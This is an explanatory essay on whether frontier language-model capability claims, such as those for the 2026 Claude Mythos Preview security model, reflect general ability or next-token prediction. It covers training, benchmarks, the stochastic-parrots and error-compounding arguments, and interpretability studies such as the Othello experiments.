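# Interpreting frontier AI capability claims: transformative ability or next-token prediction

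## What is being disputed, and how these models are built and tested

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, a word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. The companies that build these models, and some outside evaluators, report that the newest ones can find and exploit flaws in software, work through long problems and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open. Each report is a capability claim, a statement, based on a set of results, that a model can do a kind of task. Readers who accept the same results often disagree about whether they show a general ability that will change whole fields or a system that completes statistical patterns from its training data.

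In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by its account had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave access only to selected organisations. In its technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote of "a watershed moment for security". Six days later the security researcher Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play". But in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) also granted that the new models write working attacks without human help, and had no doubt that a sea change in security was coming, though he declined to say when.

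### Three questions that the argument runs together

A capability claim raises three questions: how the model produces its results, how far it exceeds earlier models, and what changes in the world because of it. Answering one does not settle the others. A model could work by crude means and still be far ahead of its predecessor, and a modest improvement could matter a great deal if it lets people do things they could not do before.

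Researchers disagree about whether a model reasons its way to an answer or reaches it by loosely recombining the text it was trained on. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds that models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Both men spoke to Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* They do not disagree about whether the models get hard problems right, and Kambhampati said "We are in wondrous times" about a recent mathematical success.

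Whether Claude Mythos Preview was "a leap" can depend on which skill is compared. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the model "a step up" in a field where performance was already rising quickly. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a benchmark score as "solid incremental progress". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates vulnerability discovery (finding a flaw that someone could abuse) from exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), and judges the model a major advance in exploit development.

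The consequences of a model's abilities depend on factors outside the model, such as how fast defenders can repair their systems and who gets access. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Barath Raghavan, Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that phones and web browsers are easy to update, while many internet-connected cars, fridges and electrical transformers are not. The same ability to find flaws would do different amounts of damage depending on the kind of device.

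Many of the cybersecurity sceptics dispute only how much Anthropic's Mythos model improves on earlier ones, or how serious the consequences will be. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", meaning that he saw no sign of it outdoing other recent AI tools. In the same post he described AI code analysers as significantly better than any traditional kind. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, thought Mythos only "incrementally better" than its recent predecessors and no immediate threat, but in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* he took the demonstration as proof that regulation and technical defences need work. Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama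 administrations, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expect much less harm than the worst scenarios imply, but neither denies in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that the model is a significant advance. The security executive Alex Stamos mocked Anthropic's "marketing schtick" in The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) but acknowledged a real threat from AI systems that hack on their own.

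None of these objections depends on a claim about next-token prediction. Citing them to support the view that the models merely complete patterns attributes to the critics an argument they did not make.

### Two accounts, each in a strong and a weak form

On the transformative account, reported results reflect general ability that will substantially change the fields concerned. In its strong form, that ability will soon match or exceed human ability at nearly everything, and society will have little time to adjust. Its best-known proponent is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His argument starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers put more computing power into them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the pattern holds for another year or two. He takes Mythos Preview as proof that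 AI models are already "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in 2023 that AI systems would become much more intelligent than people, though he gave no date in that statement. *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, leans the same way and attributes "revolutionary AI capabilities" to the model.

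The weak form of the claim is that the abilities are real, have grown in steps, and add up to large changes in particular fields, even without genius-level models. Schneier and Raghavan take this view. They call Mythos "a real but incremental step" and warn that people discount big changes that arrive gradually. They compare Mythos with the models of five years ago, which could not have found these flaws, whether or not last year's models could have. Martin takes a similar position, that Mythos is a big deal but not an apocalypse.

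The next-token prediction account holds that reported results are best explained as statistical completion of patterns from training data. Its strong form adds that these systems do nothing else, so they cannot understand or reason, however good their output looks. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the 2021 paper that named such models "stochastic parrots", argues that a learner with access only to the form of language learns only patterns in form, and Bender and Katz (2026) restate this point. David Leslie, an ethicist, wrote in 2023 that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how likely they are to occur together. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning made the related claim in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence.

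Kambhampati holds the weak form. He says the results are genuine but the popular explanation of them is wrong. In his view, models have absorbed enough examples of what reasoning looks like to assemble plausible solutions, but most of the time they have probably not learned the underlying procedure. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute similarly worries that models may be right for the wrong reasons and so fail without warning on problems that look easy. Her essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, also presents a view of AI as a social technology that, like writing or the printing press, alters society profoundly but over time. The weak forms of the two accounts are therefore compatible, since one can doubt that the models reason and still expect them to have considerable effects.

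Amodei's own forecast depends on continued exponential progress, which he writes "is not certain", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On the other side, the Quanta essay reports finding nobody who denies that reasoning models produce significant and accurate results. Views close to the strong next-token account are still common. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) argues against such views, but reports that many researchers believe language models differ too deeply from people for any human property to apply to them. People who hold this belief often justify it by pointing out that the models are trained simply to predict how a text continues. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework that sorts talk about AI into narratives of hype, doom, denial and normalcy, describes a polarised public debate in which exaggerated positions make it harder for the public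 to learn about the technology.

### How developers make a model

Both accounts draw on the way developers train these systems. Developers first split the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words that need not mean anything by themselves. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

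The model itself is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large model, had about 175 billion of them. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. An operation called attention uses context to update the network's internal representation of each token. For example, the representation of "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

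In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A number called the loss measures how badly it does:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token_i | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens the model has to predict, p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and the sum runs over all N. Suppose the text is "The kettle began to boil", each word is one token, and the model gets "The" for free. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

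| Earlier tokens | Token that came next | p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The kettle | began | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The kettle began | to | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The kettle began to | boil | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 7.82, and dividing by four gives L = 1.96. A model that had given each of these tokens a probability of about 0.14 would have the same loss. "Kettle" contributes most of the loss because many words can follow "The", and no amount of training will let a model predict it reliably. A model that has learned something about kettles can better predict "boil". If its probability for "boil" rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss would fall to 1.81.

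Training consists of many such changes. After each batch of text, a separate program works out how every parameter contributed to the error and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers L. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, and it doesn't specify how the network should compute a good probability. Much of the dispute over mechanism is about how the network learns to do this.

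The software around the model generates text by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the sequence, and running the model again on the longer sequence. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions being followed correctly and on human ratings of its replies.

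For mathematics and programming, developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model's own attempts are rewarded when a checker finds them correct. For the problem 17 × 24, the model might write sixteen attempts, and the checker compares each final number with 408. If three are right, the training program raises the probability of the token sequences in those three and lowers it for the other thirteen. The model gets no worked solution to imitate. Each reward applies to a whole attempt, so if the checker looks only at the final number, a muddled derivation that ends in 408 gets the same reward as a clean one.

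The model still emits one token at a time after this stage, but the training target is no longer the next token of a text that someone else wrote. People who say that a current model "just predicts the next token" may mean its output procedure, its pretraining, or its whole training. The phrase is accurate for the first two but incomplete for the third.

This later training is typical of reasoning models, which write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought began as a prompting technique in 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt asked them to think step by step. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model to do this without being asked. The chain of thought becomes part of the "earlier tokens" in the formula above, so it can affect the probabilities for what the model writes next. It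 can do this without being a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers dispute how often it is faithful.

### How people run and test a model

Headline results seldom come from a model alone. They usually come from a model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks its output. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple scaffold for finding security flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and give the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a flaw. The model reads the code, forms a guess, runs the program to test it, and repeats until it either writes a bug report or states that it found nothing. To keep many copies of the model from finding the same bug, the researchers first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting. They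 then assign different copies to different files, starting with the most promising. Finally, they give each report to one last copy and ask it whether the bug is real and worth attention.

A verifier is a procedure outside the model that decides whether an output is correct. To verify memory errors in software, Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it should not. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean serves the same purpose. Kambhampati and Mitchell both cite such surrounding software as one straightforward reason the best systems work as well as they do. A claim about what "the model" can do is therefore often about a model, a scaffold and a verifier together, and assessing it requires asking how much each contributed.

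Most capability claims rest on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a set way of scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, has over eight thousand elementary-school word problems. Researchers can use a benchmark to compare models, but a high score shows success on those tasks in that format, and any claim about a general skill is an inference from that result.

The inference can fail because of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, since the model may be remembering the answers. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason for testing on zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, because a model cannot have memorised a report that nobody had written. This addresses contamination in the strict sense, but a new flaw may still resemble thousands of old ones. Stenberg remarks that the AI tools he has seen find new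 instances of familiar kinds of error.

Scores also depend on how many tries the model gets. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts (p = 0.02), its chance of at least one success is 18% in ten independent attempts and 87% in a hundred. The 87% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can run a hundred attempts cheaply and has a verifier to identify a success. Without a verifier, someone has to find a successful attempt among about 98 failures.

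Putting an average p into the formula is also risky. Suppose the model succeeds on 4% of attempts at half the tasks in a benchmark and never on the rest. The average is again 2%, but with a hundred attempts at each task, the model would solve about 49% of the tasks, because retries don't help where p is zero.

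## What "next-token prediction" means, and whether it limits what a model can do

People on both sides often use "next-token prediction" to mean different things. It can describe the task that developers set during pretraining, the form in which a finished model gives its output, or the way the model works inside. Hardly anyone disputes it as a description of pretraining or of the output. The two sides disagree about whether it describes the inner workings, and about whether the training task or the output format limits what a model can do.

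### Three senses of the phrase

One of the three senses of "next-token prediction" is a theory of mechanism. According to this theory, the network calculates probabilities for the next token by tracking which words tend to follow which, without any intermediate process that deserves to be called reasoning.

A system can fit one of the three descriptions without fitting the others. A short program that multiplies 17 by 24 and then prints 4, 0 and 8 one at a time has the output format, but it gets the digits by arithmetic. A table of how often each word follows another in a library of books, when used to generate text, fits all three descriptions, and nobody thinks it reasons. Researchers have to test a large network and look inside it to find out whether it is more like the table or the multiplication program.

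The output format rules out very little by itself. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Producing text one token at a time does not by itself put any text out of a model's reach, including a mathematician's proof. It does restrict the computation before each token, because the network has a fixed number of layers. A chain of thought loosens this restriction, since the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that models that write intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than models that must answer at once.

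People who call the models parrots are making a claim about mechanism, and they cite the training as evidence. Yann LeCun instead bases his argument that errors compound on the output format. Defenders of the models usually accept "next-token prediction" as a description of both the training and the output, but deny that it implies anything about mechanism. One defender, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin, writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that the phrase is accurate for the bare model but misleading as a complete account of a product that may also include further training, search tools and databases.

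*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that anyone who reduces the models to token prediction could go further and call them "just number crunchers", since the hardware only does arithmetic. The paper says that describing a model in terms of tokens is also correct because of its training objective. But if a description above the level of arithmetic is legitimate, one above the level of tokens might be too, so the claim that the models "just" predict tokens requires a separate argument.

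### The stochastic parrots argument

The best-known attempt to supply that argument is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published in 2021. Much of the paper is about other things: the environmental and financial costs of large models, the biases in text from the web, and the lack of documentation for training data. The passage on meaning takes up a few pages, and the models it discusses are BERT, GPT-3 and their contemporaries. Its reasoning, as people now usually invoke it, runs as follows:

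1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
2. Text is only form, so this training gives the model only regularities in how words combine.
3. Reasoning and understanding require something more, namely access to what the words mean.
4. So the model's outputs do not reflect reasoning or understanding.

People who repeat the argument often leave out its claim about meaning, although the conclusion depends on it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" bases this claim on a view of language as a system that pairs forms with meanings. The training data contains only the forms, so on this view the model has nothing from which to learn the meanings. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from language-understanding tests and found that the models of the time had been relying on them. It concludes that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching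 together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

The paper argues that the output looks meaningful because people interpret language by picturing whoever produced it, including what that person believes and wants to convey, even when there is no such person. In its example, GPT-3 responded to a prompt about a Russian mercenary group with a set of questions and answers that included a long, detailed biography of the group's leader, and the reader imagines a knowledgeable informant behind the text.

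The phrase's meaning has since drifted far from this passage. In 2026 Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute) published *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, an essay on misuse of the metaphor, and Bender published an update of her own. Mitchell's title is compatible with the 2021 paper, which applied the label to language models that stitch together text, not to AI in general. According to Lin, "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data and the harms of human-like text, and became a folk theory when people detached it from that critique and used it to explain what the models are.

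The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio, who draws on Mitchell's essay, went through the 2021 passage line by line. Salvaggio (2026) uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability, and grants that this may be narrower than the original claim. A system could fit this definition and still find a flaw in a web browser, so we can't use it to predict which tasks a model will fail.

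Bender herself has made a much stronger claim. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. In one sense this is fair for a model that has only been pretrained. The pretraining loss contains no term for truth, so a true sentence and a false one count equally if they are equally likely to come next. But the claim is badly wrong about how often models are right. Someone guessing three-digit numbers at random would hit 17 × 24 = 408 once in 900 tries, and current models get such products right almost every time. Their answers also depend on the question, unlike a Magic 8 Ball's.

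### Training without a text to predict

Developers trained GPT-3 almost entirely to predict text. Current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the model's own attempts and there is no reference text to predict.

Pretraining and training on rewards from a checker can push a model in opposite directions. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a popular mistake and 30% give the right answer, and that each answer is a single token. A model that copies these proportions has an average pretraining loss of 0.61 on that token. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% and the mistake 1% has a loss of 3.23, because it assigns so little probability to the answer most of the texts contain. Pretraining therefore favours the first model, which usually repeats the mistake. If a checker instead awards 1 for the right answer and 0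 for the mistake, the first model scores 0.30 on average and the second scores 0.99, so this training favours the second.

Human ratings also change what the model is trained to produce, though they are a less reliable guide to truth. The parrot passage denies that a model's text is grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the passage, finds this denial especially hard to accept because companies use human feedback to tune the text to an imagined reader.

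Critics can answer that pretraining still accounts for the vast majority of the data and computing power. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) acknowledge this in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, though they argue for the other side. The later stages also depend on what pretraining has built, because the checker has nothing to reward if none of a model's attempts reaches the right answer. So one could say that reinforcement learning selects among abilities that came from predicting text. That may be true of many abilities, but the dispute then becomes what predicting text can build.

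Kempt and Lavie think the parrot metaphor was apt for earlier language models but want to drop it for reasoning models, which can write out an approach to a problem, test it, and use what they find to try another. They also worry that members of the public who think of these systems as parrots may underestimate them and become more vulnerable to the risks of using them.

### Does a simple objective produce a simple system?

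Hussain and colleagues criticize what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "Justaism", the habit of dismissing the idea that a model thinks or understands because it is "just" something, without saying which necessary capacity it lacks. The most common version is "it's just a next-token predictor". They reply that, by the same reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants, yet humans can do algebra. The mistake is to assume that a simple objective can only produce a simple system.

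They also consider the objection "it's just a machine". They grant that if cognition is human by definition, machines have none. But they consider that definition unproductive, and point out that biologists learned a lot once they allowed that animals might have capacities previously attributed only to people.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* develops the evolutionary comparison into an argument about levels. Alexander compares the process that shaped the human brain with the process that shapes a language model. He relies on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensations and correcting itself when it is wrong.

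| Level | Human brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction | Companies, which design for profit |
| Learning rule | Predict the next sensation | Predict the next token |
| What learning builds | A model of the world and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a model of the world |
| Low-level workings | Patterns of activity in neurons | Geometric operations on lists of numbers |

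Alexander argues that critics compare the model and the person at different levels. They describe the model by its learning rule and the person by what learning has built, and then conclude that only the person thinks. At the level where the model is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of sensations. A person doing a sum doesn't feel as if they are predicting anything, and they aren't thinking about reproduction, although evolution shaped their brain for it. A monk can even use such a brain to choose celibacy.

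The comparison with evolution shows that a model trained to predict text need not work by looking up word statistics in a table. This holds even if predictive coding is wrong, and Astral Codex Ten presents the match between predictive coding and token prediction as close but inexact. The comparison does not show what mechanism a language model has learned, because an objective that could produce a model of the world might also produce a huge collection of shortcuts that happen to work on most text. Hussain and colleagues give a reason to expect more than shortcuts. People write with purposes, so a network that represents those purposes should predict their writing better. This suggests that training favours such representations, but finding out whether networks have formed them requires experiments on their internals. Hussain and colleagues leave that question open and make no positive case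 that the models have cognition.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a similar verdict about arguments from a model's history. It distinguishes two kinds of argument against attributing a mind to a model, one based on how the model came about and the other on its failures on unfamiliar problems. It argues that neither is decisive and that both tend to assume their conclusions. The training history, for instance, counts heavily against a model only for someone who already believes that prediction cannot give rise to beliefs or thoughts. As for the failures, Keller and Eisenmann object to treating cognition as something a system either has or lacks. If any significant gap between people and models on a task proved that the models lacked the ability altogether, partial ability would be impossible and there would be no reason to look at the successes.

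### What text alone does not supply

The charge of Justaism does not apply to the most careful version of the parrot argument, which Hussain and colleagues expressly exempt. In the 2020 paper on which the parrot passage draws, Bender and Alexander Koller objected specifically that the training data contain form without meaning. That objection would apply however complicated the resulting network was.

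The comparison with evolution doesn't answer it either, because animals evolved, and people learn, in contact with the things their predictions are about. In Alexander's example, a tiger causes the sight of the tiger, its roar and the pain of its bite. A language model trained on text learns about tigers from what people wrote about them. Astral Codex Ten leaves several arguments for a later article, and the difference between tokens and sensations is probably the most important of them.

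One possible reply to the grounding objection is that text carries a lot of information about the world, because people who deal with the world wrote it. Another is that contact with the world matters much more for some tasks than for others. A formal proof is correct if every step follows the rules, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies this from the form alone. Mathematicians trust Lean no less for its having no access to what a prime number "means". Whether an input crashes a program is a fact about a computer, and a scaffold can run the program and return the result to the model as text. The grounding objection is therefore weakest in mathematics and hacking, the fields with the most striking capability claims.

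The objection that a model works only with text has more force where the facts lie outside any text the system can obtain or check. Salvaggio discusses a model that looks up whether a train has left the station. The live timetable makes the model more useful, but on Salvaggio's view it changes little about meaning, because the model still receives only more text. Lin emphasizes usefulness. GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. These positions are compatible, because Salvaggio is discussing what it takes for words to refer to a train, and Lin is discussing how often a system answers correctly.

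Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. He thinks current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, but not the human kind, because they lack bodies, do not keep learning after training ends, and have no stable internal state. If understanding requires a body or an intention to communicate, then the conclusion of the parrot argument is right, or nearly so, but it is no reason to expect a model to fail at a proof.

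Felin and Holweg, in a 2024 paper that Kempt and Lavie discuss, make a version of the argument that has consequences for performance. They argue that people approach the world with causal expectations, which let them reject a claim as impossible even when it resembles many true ones. A system that works from past data has no such expectations, so it may treat two questions alike because their wording is similar, even when the causes involved are quite different. Kempt and Lavie accept this explanation for the common-sense mistakes that reasoning models still make, and they call the models' reasoning brittle because it lacks grounding. But they also think the models' ability to correct themselves shows more capacity than the theory allows.

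The replies to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also mostly leave its point about accountability unaddressed. The paper suggests distinguishing communication from merely steering output towards a topic or style by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This accountability matters little for a proof that a checker has accepted, but it matters a lot for medical or legal advice that nobody checks.

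### LeCun's argument that errors compound

LeCun's best-known argument against language models needs no theory of meaning. It concerns any system that is autoregressive, which means that each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun set it out in social media posts, which *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (a Japanese page whose title means roughly "autoregressive LLMs always go wrong") reproduces. Picture all the correct answers to a question as the branches of a tree, and let e be the probability that any given token leaves the tree. Then

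P(an answer of n tokens is correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun argues that the probability of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He allows that training can reduce e, the chance of an error at each token, but says it cannot remove the problem. He concludes that a real solution would require models that are not autoregressive.

If e, the chance of an error at each step, is 1%, an answer of 100 steps is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. If the system catches and repairs nine in ten errors as they occur, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises to 37%.

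| Lasting errors per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the rate of lasting errors, e, tenfold lets a model give answers ten times as long with the same chance of success. LeCun is right that for any fixed e above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly fail. But people want answers of finite length, and an answer of length n is likely to succeed if e is small compared with 1/n. The formula alone gives no reason to think that training and error-checking can't make e that small.

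The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so that one mistake doesn't change the chance of the next, and that errors can't be recovered from. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether these assumptions hold for the systems people run in practice. He writes that if a model in which errors are recoverable fits the data better, LeCun's argument is false as a description of those systems.

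A small change to the assumptions makes a very large difference. Suppose that at each step a system on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and a system that has gone wrong finds its way back with probability r. After many steps, the chance that it is on the right track settles at

r / (r + e)

With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is 91% after either 1,000 or 100,000 steps. LeCun's formula is the special case where r = 0.

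Reinforcement learning gives a language model practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Published text seldom contains a mistake followed by its correction, so a model trained only to continue such text has few examples to learn from. After writing a wrong line, it may well continue as a text containing that line would. In reinforcement learning, if the model makes a slip while working out 17 × 24, corrects it and finishes with 408, the checker rewards the whole attempt, including the correction.

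External checks help more directly. Take a task of 1,000 steps with e = 1% and split it into 100 blocks of ten steps. Each block comes out right about 90% of the time. If a perfect verifier inspects each block and the system repeats the ones that fail, it will need about 111 block attempts on average to complete the task correctly. Without the verifier, it would almost never do so. But few tasks have a perfect verifier for every intermediate stage, and a mistaken plan can go undetected through many blocks that each look fine.

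LeCun has acknowledged part of this. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, he called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who then asked whether the process might correct itself. But LeCun repeated his conclusion in September 2025, adding that such models are "not controllable", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

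LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, put more weight on other limits. LeCun says that a "pure LLM" does no search. Systems that generate many candidates and use a second network to pick the best do search, but he no longer counts them as pure language models. He also notes that when the outputs are programs or proofs, a system can run or check them to rate its own work. That concession covers much of what developers now build, since headline results usually come from a model with a scaffold and a verifier. His remaining objection is that people can ask an unlimited number of questions but developers can train for only some of them, so a system that seemed brilliant may suddenly give nonsense on a version of a question it was not trained for.

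### Experiments on long tasks

A model may fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or lacked a fact, rather than because its errors compounded. To test compounding separately, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models both the plan and the facts, so the only difficulty was carrying out the steps correctly turn after turn. In their synthetic task, the model has a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn it receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

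Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. The formula predicts this. If errors are independent, a model with error rate e per step has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. On a benchmark of short questions, those two accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. Progress on short tests can therefore appear to be levelling off while the length of task that a model can finish grows tenfold, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

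But the errors were not independent. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and the experimenters traced part of the fall to the models' earlier mistakes, which made new ones more likely. For these models, LeCun's formula would have been too optimistic if e were measured on the first few steps. Making the models larger did not remove the effect. Letting them write out a chain of thought before each answer greatly reduced it and allowed them to carry out many more steps in a single turn, even though they were still producing one token at a time.

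## What models learn inside by predicting text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known case that a network can learn more than word statistics by predicting text. He gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer on the last page, so the next token is the name. Word statistics are little help here because all the suspects' names appear throughout the book, but a reader who has followed the clues can predict the right one. Sutskever concluded that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that led someone to write it.

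### From better prediction to a model of the world

Sutskever treats prediction as a form of data compression, as Pietsch explains in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). A computer can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Take a long table of a planet's positions. Someone who knows the law of gravity can replace the table with the law and a few starting values. On Sutskever's view, training pushes a network towards short descriptions of this kind. Spelled out, the argument is:

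1. People write in response to the world and to what they think and want, and these causes leave patterns in the text.
2. A predictor that represents the causes can reach a lower loss than one that tracks only which words go together.
3. Training lowers the loss.
4. So a model that has trained for long enough will represent the causes.

Representing the causes would almost certainly help the model predict text, but as with the comparison with evolution, the model might have learned many shortcuts instead. Developers stop training long before the loss is as low as it could be. If the shortcuts are quicker to learn and lower the loss nearly as much, training may put little pressure on the model to replace them with representations of the real causes.

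The detective novel shows how weak the pressure to follow clues can be. Suppose the book has 100,000 tokens and four suspects. A model that guesses gives the murderer's name a probability of 25%, and one that has followed the clues gives it 95%. The difference lowers the average loss over the book by about 0.00001. A slightly better sense of where this author puts commas could lower it more. Following clues presumably helps with many other tokens in many other books, so the total pressure is larger, but nobody can work out how large by reasoning alone. Sutskever's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the condition that the model predicts "well enough".

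Pietsch, a philosopher of science, proposes a way that text could reveal causes. Training data contain huge numbers of passages that differ in some details, and some of these continue the same way while others continue differently. A network can learn which details make a difference by comparing these passages, much as an experimenter does by varying one condition at a time. Unlike an experimenter, however, the network can't choose what to vary and is limited to the variation that writers happened to produce. Pietsch therefore claims that what the network learns matches the world only if the training texts are suitable.

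### The Othello experiments

Researchers can test the argument most cleanly when they know exactly what produced the data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The researchers trained a small network to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of squares, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the network did almost as well when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

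They then looked for a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. They used a probe, a second and much smaller network, to predict from that activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's activity until the probe read a board with one disc flipped. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. They differed from the legal moves on that board by an average of 0.12 squares, compared with 2.68 without the edit. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe could read the board if it distinguished "my disc" from "your disc" instead of black from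 white.

So predicting a sequence can lead a network to represent what produced the sequence, and to use that representation. But Othello is an easy case, because it has only 64 squares and exact rules, and the network trained on millions of error-free games.

### Circuit tracing in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The team therefore trained a second network to reproduce the model's activity using "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a diagram of which features drove which others. They tested the diagram by suppressing or boosting features in the original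 model and checking whether the output changed as the diagram implied.

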